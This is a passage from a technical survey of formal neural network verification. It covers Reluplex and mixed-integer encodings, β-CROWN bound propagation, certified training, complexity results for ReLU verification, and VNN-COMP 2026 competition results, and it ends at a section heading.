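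General-purpose solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical search with arithmetic, tend to work through these alternatives one by one. *Reluplex* postpones this work. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by representing each neuron with two variables, its values before and after the ReLU. These values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation while the algorithm searches for a solution, and it fixes one violation at a time.

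On the small network, a search for y > 2.5 could start with x1 = 1, x2 = 0.3 and h1 = h2 = 1.3, so that y = 2.6. h1 matches z1, which is 1.3, but h2 is too high because z2 is only 0.7. Lowering h2 to 0.7 reduces y to 2. To bring y back to 2.6, the solver raises h1 to 1.9, which no longer matches z1. Moving x2 to 0.9 raises z1 to 1.9 to match h1, but it also lowers z2 to 0.1, so h2 is too high again. The repairs can't succeed because no input gives an output above 2. After five repairs to the same neuron, the 2017 implementation split it into its active and inactive cases. For this query, the splits lead to the same cases as before, and the linear inequalities have no solution in any of them.

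On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons. It kept tightening the bounds on each variable as it searched, which fixed the states of the remaining neurons. When two bounds contradicted each other, it traced the contradiction to the split that caused it and undid every later split at once. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, while none of the four general SMT solvers it was compared with solved more than two.

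Mixed-integer programming, the method of *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), replaces the logical alternatives with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Bunel and colleagues give the encoding for a neuron with input z, output h and a 0-or-1 variable δ:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third inequality forces h to be 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The solver then maximises y subject to these constraints.

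The solver usually begins by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This reduces the inequalities to the triangle relaxation, and the largest y for the small network is then 3. One solution that reaches 3 has x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both δ values at 0.75 and both hidden values at 1.5. Since the original problem doesn't allow a δ of 0.75, the solver fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1, which amounts to splitting on that neuron. The final maximum is 2.

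Both encodings are sound and complete for ReLU networks when the solver uses exact arithmetic, but Reluplex's implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Its developers acknowledge that this did not guarantee soundness.

Activation functions without straight pieces are harder to encode. The sigmoid function follows a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and Albarghouthi encloses it in a row of rectangles. For example, the encoding allows every output between 0.5 and 0.73 for any input between 0 and 1. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because an apparent counterexample may rely on an output that the sigmoid never produces for that input.

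### Bound propagation on graphics processors

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every subproblem, which gave good bounds but was slow. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. However, CROWN on its own calculates bounds over the whole input region and cannot use the conditions that earlier splits have added.

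The problem appears when the verifier computes a lower bound on y for the case where both neurons of the small network are active. In this case y = 2x1, which has a minimum of −2 over the full square. But both neurons are active only if x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Adding these conditions gives 2x1 ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative.

The method that Wang and colleagues introduced, β-CROWN, includes such conditions by means of multipliers, β1 and β2, which may take any value from zero upwards. Since z1 and z2 are not negative in this case, subtracting multiples of them from y can only lower it:

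y ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

The bound is still −2 when both multipliers are 0, but it rises to 0 when both are 1 because everything on the right cancels. The verifier improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, and any permitted values give a valid bound.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur for any input, but CROWN may still compute a bound for such an empty case that fails to prove the property. Once the verifier has split every neuron, it cannot resolve that case with CROWN alone. In β-CROWN, the bound for an empty case can grow without limit, which shows that the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with splitting on ReLUs is sound and complete, whereas plain CROWN needs a linear programming solver to be complete.

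If the limits on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as linear programming on the same subproblem. β-CROWN can also improve those limits as it optimises α and β, which may give a tighter bound than linear programming. In practice it runs only a few steps of gradient ascent, which makes the bound slightly looser but leaves time to examine many more subproblems. On the image classifier mentioned above, a verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 subproblems per query on average. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing neurons, examined about 500 times as many in a tenth of the time, although the two ran on different hardware.

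The current version of α,β-CROWN combines several of the methods in this section. According to Ladner and colleagues, it tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every actual solution satisfies. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming, with bounds on the hidden neurons computed by α-CROWN. It also extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs to sigmoid and other smooth functions.

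### When each kind of split pays

Input splitting works best when few inputs vary. It is simple to implement, every box contains real inputs, and a smaller box narrows the ranges in all layers, whereas splitting on a neuron deep in the network may do little for the layers before it. But a useful reduction often requires cutting several inputs, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that the number of boxes then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) likewise considers input splitting impractical for images. A neuron usually depends on many inputs, so one neuron split restricts all of them together.

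Bunel and colleagues tested input splitting and neuron splitting on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. Their best input-splitting method tried halving each input in turn, quickly estimated the resulting bounds, and kept the most useful split. It settled 98.4% of the queries within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours each. The kind of split explains little of this gap, since a simpler input-splitting method and a neuron-splitting method performed about equally well when both recomputed tight bounds after every split. Most of the gain came from recomputing these bounds and choosing splits well.

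The results were different for classifiers of MNIST digits, where 784 pixels could vary. The input-splitting method solved only a few of the easy queries. The neuron-splitting method with tight bounds solved none within the 100-second limit, because each bound took too long to compute. BaBSR, which also splits on neurons but uses bounds that are faster to compute and a better rule for choosing which neuron to split, did best. So with many inputs, neuron splitting is worthwhile only if the verifier can process subproblems quickly and choose its splits well.

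Bunel and colleagues also found an exception among networks with few inputs. They built small networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which neurons in the same layer had very similar weights. Input splitting performed worst on these, and mixed-integer programming performed best. Neurons with similar weights tend to change state together, so fixing one neuron's state reveals much about the others. BaBSR did poorly on these networks because it estimates the effect of each split as if the other neurons stayed the same.

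The choice between splitting on inputs and splitting on neurons can also depend on the activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting works with any activation function. Splitting on neurons gives a complete method only if the function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Splitting a sigmoid at zero leaves two curves, which the verifier still has to approximate.

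### Training a network to be easy to verify

Engineers can also make the proof easier by changing the network. Suppose they replaced the small network with

g = ReLU(2x1).

Interval bounds prove that g ≤ 2 on the square without splitting. But at (0, 1) the original network outputs 1 and g outputs 0. If 1 is the correct output there, g is easier to verify but less accurate.

Certified training makes this kind of trade automatically. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the network answers a training example poorly. Robust training aims to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the permitted region around each example. Calculating this exactly would require solving a verification problem for every example at every step. Adversarial training therefore estimates it with an attack such as projected gradient descent, which may miss the worst input and so underestimate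 the loss. Certified training calculates guaranteed lower bounds on the margins between the correct label and its rivals, and these give an upper bound on the loss. Reducing this upper bound, called the verified loss, trains the network to give good answers throughout the region and to have bounds that can be used to prove it.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art methods calculate the verified loss with interval bounds, and describes this success as perhaps surprising because the bounds are loose. However, interval bounds take little compute, and training can tighten them. The radius of a range depends on |W|, so large weights widen it even when their effects would cancel in the actual network. Training against interval bounds therefore discourages the kind of cancellation that made the bounds fail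 on the small network. Albarghouthi mentions a related approach that trains most ReLUs to stay in one state, so that a verifier has fewer undecided neurons to split.

Training on the verified loss from the start tends to be unstable. An early method by Gowal and colleagues began with ordinary training and gradually increased both the size of the region and the weight on the verified loss. Newer methods combine verified and adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

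w × (verified loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Another, SABR, uses an attack to find a damaging input and calculates interval bounds only for a small box around it. This box leaves out most of the permitted region, so SABR's loss can be lower than the true worst case and proves nothing. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier that checks the finished network.

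Certified training generally produces networks that are much less accurate on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones. Settings such as w control the trade-off between this ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. Researchers have usually reported one setting per method, so comparisons depend on the trade-off each team chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's full range of best trade-offs, where neither measure could improve without the other getting worse. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where provable robustness was the priority. Many of the trade-offs they found were better on both measures than previously published results, which suggests that poor tuning caused part of the reported loss of accuracy.

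## Why cost depends on the property and the number of inputs

Tight bounds and good splitting rules keep the number of subproblems manageable on many queries. No known method does so on every query. Complexity theory suggests that none will, because such a method would also solve many problems in logic, scheduling and circuit design that have no known efficient algorithm.

### A logic formula as a network

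The argument starts from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of these values makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a list of alternatives, such as

x1 or (not x2) or x3.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. For SAT, the evidence is a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method for it exists.

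Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, turn any SAT formula into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A plain variable gets weight −1, a negated variable gets weight +1, and the bias is 1 minus the number of negated variables. For the clause above this gives

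q = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3).

The clause is false only when x1 and x3 are false and x2 is true, and then q = 1. For the other seven assignments, the expression in brackets is zero or negative, so q = 0. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. It equals 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less if any clause is false.

This translation is still incorrect, because the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, then q = ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and the same happens for every clause with three different variables. So y1 = 1 even if no assignment satisfies the formula. To rule out such inputs, the network has two more hidden neurons for each variable, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Their difference is x when x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x when x > 0.5, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output, y2, is the sum of these differences.

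The query is whether some input in the unit box gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. The answer is "sat" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the input the verifier returns is a satisfying assignment. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and 2 outputs. The largest formulas Manino and colleagues used have 144 variables and 864 clauses, which gives 1,152 hidden neurons. Because the translation is quick, a verifier that settled every ReLU query in polynomial time would also solve SAT in polynomial time, so verification is NP-hard.

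*Reluplex* contained an earlier version of this proof, with a different test for keeping inputs near 0 or 1:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. At x = 2ε, for example, the left side is zero if ε is small. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if the weights and biases can take only three values: one positive, one negative and zero.

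Sälzer and Lange also corrected the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof did not show that a counterexample could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. As evidence of a violation, their proof instead uses an activation pattern, which records whether each neuron is active. With the pattern fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program determines in polynomial time whether any allowed input produces that pattern and violates the property.

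Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the opposite question, whether the property holds for every allowed input, is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to a problem in coNP always has short evidence, but a "yes" answer may not. VNN-COMP's organisers can thus check a claimed violation by running the network once, but they have no equally quick general check for a claimed proof. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, some true properties have no proof of polynomial length in any format.

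### What hardness says about a particular network

NP-hardness concerns how a method's running time grows over an unlimited family of queries, so it doesn't predict the time for one network. The proof for the small network needed three cases, but a network with a million neurons may need only one if each neuron keeps the same state throughout the region. NP-hardness also doesn't apply to methods that may answer "unknown", such as interval bounds, which take polynomial time on every ReLU network but leave some true properties unproved.

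The hard networks could still depend on exact weights, such as 1 and 0.5, that training would never produce. Soltanalian (2026) examined this possibility in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* using smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks a network, random noise shifts every weight and bias, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it is slow on some contrived problems.

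Verification has no such general guarantee. Soltanalian's networks have one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause (plus one inactive neuron), and their highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is known to be NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 for one of the others, so the verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 190. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, moves the output by less than 6 on average, so it almost never changes the answer. If a verifier ran in polynomial time on average under this noise for every starting network, it would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT, which most researchers consider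 impossible.

The theorem shows that small irregularities in the weights are not enough to make every network easy to verify. Soltanalian says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In the theorem, an adversary still chooses the network, whereas certified training deliberately produces networks that are easier to verify.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that verification remains NP-complete when the network rounds its calculations to a fixed number of bits. An earlier result placed the verification of rounded networks at the level of PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but possibly far more time. This suggested that rounding made verification harder, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the earlier result's richer specification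 language, which could refer to individual bits, and not to the rounding.

### Undecided neurons, varying inputs and depth

If k neurons are undecided, there are at most 2^k combinations of active and inactive states, and each takes one linear program to check. That means up to about a million programs for 20 undecided neurons, and about 2 × 10^90 if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are undecided. Sälzer and Lange observe that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the query grows.

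The number of undecided neurons, k, depends on both the property and the network. A small ε around one image may leave most neurons decided, whereas a rule that covers the whole domain usually leaves many more undecided. Verifying a property of two runs involves two copies of every neuron. If one copy has k undecided neurons, the pair can have 2k, which squares the limit on the number of cases.

How well input splitting works depends instead on the number of inputs that may vary in the query, called the effective input dimension. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 2^5 = 32 boxes. Doing the same for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, gives 2^3072 boxes, or about 10^925. A verifier need not halve every range, but this example shows how little one round of cuts achieves when many inputs matter.

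Inputs that stay fixed don't count toward the effective input dimension, because the verifier can multiply them by their weights and add the results to the first layer's biases. If only five values of an image may change, the effective input dimension is five. The way engineers write a property can therefore considerably change the computation needed to verify it. For example, the MetaRoom queries have an effective input dimension of 5,376, although one number would describe the camera's motion. Global robustness of an ACAS Xu network involves two sets of five inputs, so halving every range gives 1,024 boxes instead of 32.

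Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of neuron states can actually occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes state along a straight line if there are two inputs, and n lines divide the plane into at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. For n = 2 this gives the four triangles of the small network. With more inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so at most 2,369,936 of its 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations can occur. For d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly as n^d.

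Each further layer can cut every region again, so a network with L hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(Ld) regions. For ACAS Xu this bound is 50^30, about 10^51, which is far below 2^300 but still far too many regions to enumerate. For images the exponent Ld is so large that 2^k is usually the smaller bound.

Depth can produce many regions even when there is only one input and few neurons. The function

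g(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If the result passes through the same two neurons again, the graph has two peaks, and each repetition doubles the number. Ten hidden layers with 20 neurons in total give a graph with 1,024 straight pieces. A single hidden layer with 20 neurons can't produce more than 21.

Deep networks can still be hard to verify when they are narrow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time when every layer has one neuron, because the network then computes a function of one variable that only rises or only falls and has few pieces. But verification becomes hard at very small widths, near the width at which networks can first represent complicated functions.

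Networks that run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input, can be harder still to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the problem of approximating the worst output such a loop can reach when the network is four neurons wide. This is NP-hard if the query's size is taken to grow with the number of repetitions. If that number is instead written in binary, the problem is NEXP-hard, so some instances take exponential time or more even if P = NP. Without a limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can solve every case.

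### What a fixed number of inputs guarantees

The limit on the number of regions leads to an algorithm. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The algorithm starts with the whole input space, where every neuron in the first hidden layer receives a linear function of the inputs. It cuts the space wherever one of these functions is zero and keeps the regions with a non-empty interior. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer also receives linear functions, and the algorithm cuts again. After the last hidden layer, it solves linear programs in each region to check the property.

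The running time is n^(Ld) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the query. This is polynomial if the number of inputs, d, and the number of hidden layers, L, are both fixed. But the exponent grows with d, so doubling the number of inputs squares n^(Ld). A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n and take, for example, 2^d multiplied by a fixed polynomial. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

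*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gave an algorithm of this kind for a related question, whether a single ReLU layer maps two different inputs to the same output. The question remained open for verification until Froese and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists, even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof uses a graph problem. The nodes of a graph have k colours, and the task is to find one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined. The corresponding network has only k inputs, one per colour. Each node has a whole number as its code. For each colour, the network adds at most 1 to its output when the corresponding input is near the code of a node of that colour. For each pair of colours, it adds at most 1 more when the sum of the two inputs is near the sum of the codes of two joined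 nodes. The codes are chosen so that each sum identifies a single pair of nodes.

With three colours, three single inputs and three pairs of inputs contribute to the output. The output reaches 6 if the graph contains the required three nodes, and otherwise it never exceeds 5. A verifier that checks whether the output can exceed 5 therefore solves the graph problem. Since k colours need only k inputs, a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for verification would give one for the graph problem, and experts think it very unlikely that such an algorithm exists.

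A stronger result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproved but widely used. It says that the time needed to solve SAT with three alternatives per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent in the running time of any general verification algorithm must grow in proportion to d for a fixed number of layers. Enumerating regions is then close to the best possible in the worst case. Branch and bound can still be much faster on a particular query, because it discards large parts of the input space without listing the regions inside them.

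Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with one input if the network's depth is unlimited. In their construction, a single number can encode a whole assignment of truth values to the variables of a logic formula, provided that the network has enough layers to decode it. The early layers extract the number's digits one at a time, and each digit identifies a variable to set to true. The remaining layers evaluate the formula.

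### How the kinds of property compare

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, compared several input-output properties by translating each into the others. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied how hard it is to count violations rather than find one. The following comparison for ReLU networks combines their results with those of Froese and colleagues.

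| Question | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| Can some allowed input produce an output in a given set? | NP-complete |
| Does an output-range rule hold for every allowed input? | coNP-complete |
| Is the label stable around one input (L-infinity)? | coNP-complete |
| Do close inputs always give close scores (L-infinity)? | coNP-complete |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | coNP-complete |
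| Is the Lipschitz constant at least a given number? | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Does no smaller network compute the same function? | No harder than Π₂ᵖ, the level above coNP; exact level unknown |
| How many inputs on a grid violate the property? | #P-complete |

Equivalence shows how Wurm's translations work. To compare networks f and g, one combines them into a classifier whose scores are f_j(x) − g_j(x) and g_j(x) − f_j(x) for every output j, plus one score that is always 0. If f and g differ on some input, at least one of these differences is positive there. The networks are therefore equal exactly when no score ever exceeds the constant 0, which is a robustness property with an unlimited radius.

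Such translations take polynomial time, but they may double the number of neurons and inputs. This doubling doesn't affect the complexity class, although it may square the number of cases.

Even for one network, two rules of the same kind can differ greatly in cost. Given a graph, Soltanalian assigns an input between 0 and 1 to each node and adds

ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i) = |x_i − x_j|

for every edge. The largest possible output is the greatest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are divided into two. Finding this number is a well-known NP-hard problem, so an upper limit on the output is hard to verify. A lower limit is easy. All the output weights are positive, so a solver that minimises the output never benefits from making a hidden value larger than necessary. It needs only the linear constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and one linear program gives the exact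 minimum.

Finding a Lipschitz constant means finding the steepest region. For L-infinity, the steepness of a region is the sum of the absolute slopes in all inputs. The small network's constant is 2, the same factor as in its global robustness bound. Froese and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, even estimating the Lipschitz constant to within a constant factor is NP-hard. In their examples, which build on the problem about coloured graphs, the network is zero everywhere if the graph doesn't contain the required nodes, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so even an estimate off by a factor of a million would distinguish the two cases.

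Some networks with special structure are exceptions. If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the small network, Froese and colleagues can compute the constant for L-infinity by solving 2^d linear programs, however deep the network is. For L1, which measures distance as the sum of the changes to all inputs, 2d programs are enough. Depth also affects how hard it is to decide whether a network always outputs zero, which takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is coNP-hard with two.

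Minimisation seems harder because showing that a network isn't minimal requires finding a smaller network and proving that the two are equivalent. The equivalence problem alone is coNP-complete. Removing neurons one at a time won't always find a smaller network. In Wurm's example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so a network without hidden neurons can compute it, but deleting either neuron or both changes the function. Wurm leaves open whether minimisation is complete for its complexity class.

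Checking for a backdoor has a similar structure. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that, when added to an input, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. A verifier can check one candidate trigger against all inputs, but it must also search through the possible triggers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* argues that a bounded number of ordinary verification queries can't replace this search.

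Counting the inputs that violate a property requires more information than checking whether any do, since a standard verifier can stop at the first violation. Marzari and colleagues place the inputs on a finite grid because a continuous region usually contains either no violations or infinitely many. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. In a worked example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) violated the property.

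The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Marzari and colleagues' proof that counting violations is #P-complete relies on a one-to-one match between satisfying assignments and violating inputs in the *Reluplex* construction. But the faulty test in that construction also accepts values between 0 and 1, so the match can fail on a fine grid. Manino and colleagues' repaired network restores the match because y2 = 0 forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1.

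### Other distances and activation functions

Wurm's coNP results assume that the activation function is piecewise linear and that the distance is L1 or L-infinity. Once the state of each neuron is known, linear inequalities can then describe the whole query. If the network has no activation function, there are no states to guess, and the robustness and equivalence questions take polynomial time. Wurm proves that checking a given Lipschitz bound around one input is coNP-complete for L-infinity, but shows only that it is in coNP for L1.

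For L2, ordinary straight-line distance, the permitted region is a ball with a curved surface. Wurm shows that local robustness is at least as hard to verify for L2 as for L-infinity. The proof that the problem is in coNP doesn't apply to L2, because linear inequalities can't describe the ball, but this alone doesn't show that L2 is harder.

Smooth activation functions cause a more basic difficulty. The values of a sigmoid are generally not fractions, so a computer can't write them exactly, and comparing two nearly equal scores may require unlimited precision. Wurm notes that for functions similar to the exponential, verification could be as hard as a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, which nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve.

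Practical verifiers avoid exact comparisons by allowing a small tolerance. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a version of the problem in which the verifier may give either answer when the result falls within that tolerance. In this version, the hardness results for repeated networks extend to every common smooth activation function if the network is six neurons wide instead of four.

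## What verification costs in practice

Researchers have to measure how long verifiers take on queries written in practice, because worst-case theory doesn't predict this. The broadest measurements come from VNN-COMP 2026, whose organisers ran thirteen tools on a common set of queries with fixed time limits.

### Rules and results of VNN-COMP 2026

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a benchmark is a set of related queries. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the networks, the properties and a time limit for each query. The time limits in a benchmark are supposed to total at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this. The participating teams then vote, and the benchmarks that at least half of them want form the regular track. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had another six with 245 queries.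 The regular track had grown since 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 regular benchmarks and eight teams, one of which withdrew.

The organisers rent the machines from Amazon, and each team picks one of three types that cost the same. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The other three ran on 64 virtual processors without a graphics processor. A tool that finishes within the time limit gets no extra points for speed. On each benchmark the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

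Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Total settled | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
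| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the queries and Vibecheck 92.1%. Vibecheck was new to the competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which mostly used the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

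SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier. It runs a projected gradient descent attack, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither settles the query. It never splits a query into cases. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the violations in the competition can therefore be found with little computation, and the more elaborate methods help mainly on properties that hold.

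When α,β-CROWN found a violation in a classifier for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it usually took a little over a second, while most of its proofs took between 20 and 60 seconds.

### Why the totals don't carry over to other networks

α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate in the competition depends heavily on how the proposers selected the queries, so the tool could settle a different share of the queries about another network.

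Some benchmark proposers removed easy cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses colour photographs in 100 classes, and its proposers left out every image for which plain CROWN could prove robustness. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of what remained, so its success rate on randomly chosen images would have been higher. For another benchmark, Relusplitter, the proposers rewrote networks to have more undecided neurons while still computing the same function. Other benchmarks are easy. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries on one about malware classification.

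Results also depend on time limits. The CORA benchmark, which its proposers designed to reward speed, allows an average of 30 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN left 28 of the 180 queries unresolved. A longer run might have resolved some of them.

The total also gives benchmarks with many queries more weight than the score does. Nearly a third of all regular queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries. Without safeNLP, the share of queries that α,β-CROWN settled falls to 90.9%.

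The tools and benchmarks are also not independent of each other. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and several benchmarks return year after year, which gives developers time to adapt to them. Teams may also tune their tools' parameters for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers stress that their tool runs without such tuning, and the organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future rounds.

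α,β-CROWN left 208 regular queries unsolved. Of these, 77 involved small vision transformers, 63 involved the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, 28 came from the CORA benchmark, and 22 came from a benchmark of networks with certified training.

### Network size, number of inputs and width of the region

The benchmarks vary enormously in the size of their networks and in effective input dimension. The following table compares some of them, with α,β-CROWN's results:

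| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (image generator) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifier) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifier) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
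| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, the largest network in the table, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG16 and only 61.5% of those about the transformers.

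Larger networks take more computation to verify even when few inputs vary, because each bound requires a calculation through the whole network. The tool nnenum settled 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries but only one of the 21 image-generator queries, although the networks in both benchmarks have five inputs. The architecture may partly explain this gap, since nnenum is designed for ReLU networks and some of the generators contain transformers. The strongest tools handled both benchmarks, and three of them settled all the ACAS Xu queries, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017.

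Effective input dimension can also be a poor guide to difficulty if the width of the input region is ignored. MetaRoom lets 5,376 pixel values vary, but only as much as a tiny camera movement changes them, so most neurons stay in one state. ACAS Xu has five inputs, but some of its properties cover a large part of the possible flight situations. The Python tool n2v settled 96% of the MetaRoom queries but only 63% of the ACAS Xu queries.

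The figure of about 150,000 inputs for VGG16 is the size of the whole image, but the queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, close to the time limit. These results therefore don't show that verifiers can routinely handle 150,000 freely varying inputs.

The extended track included two new benchmarks, based on ACAS Xu, with properties that compare runs or networks. One concerns monotonicity, and four tools found violations for all 50 of its queries. The other compares networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and found violations of the other four, with an average time limit of 100 seconds. PyRAT settled 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA's own verifier 32, and no other tool scored. Such comparisons are now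 practical for networks with a few hundred neurons, but few tools can make them.

### What certified training leaves unproved

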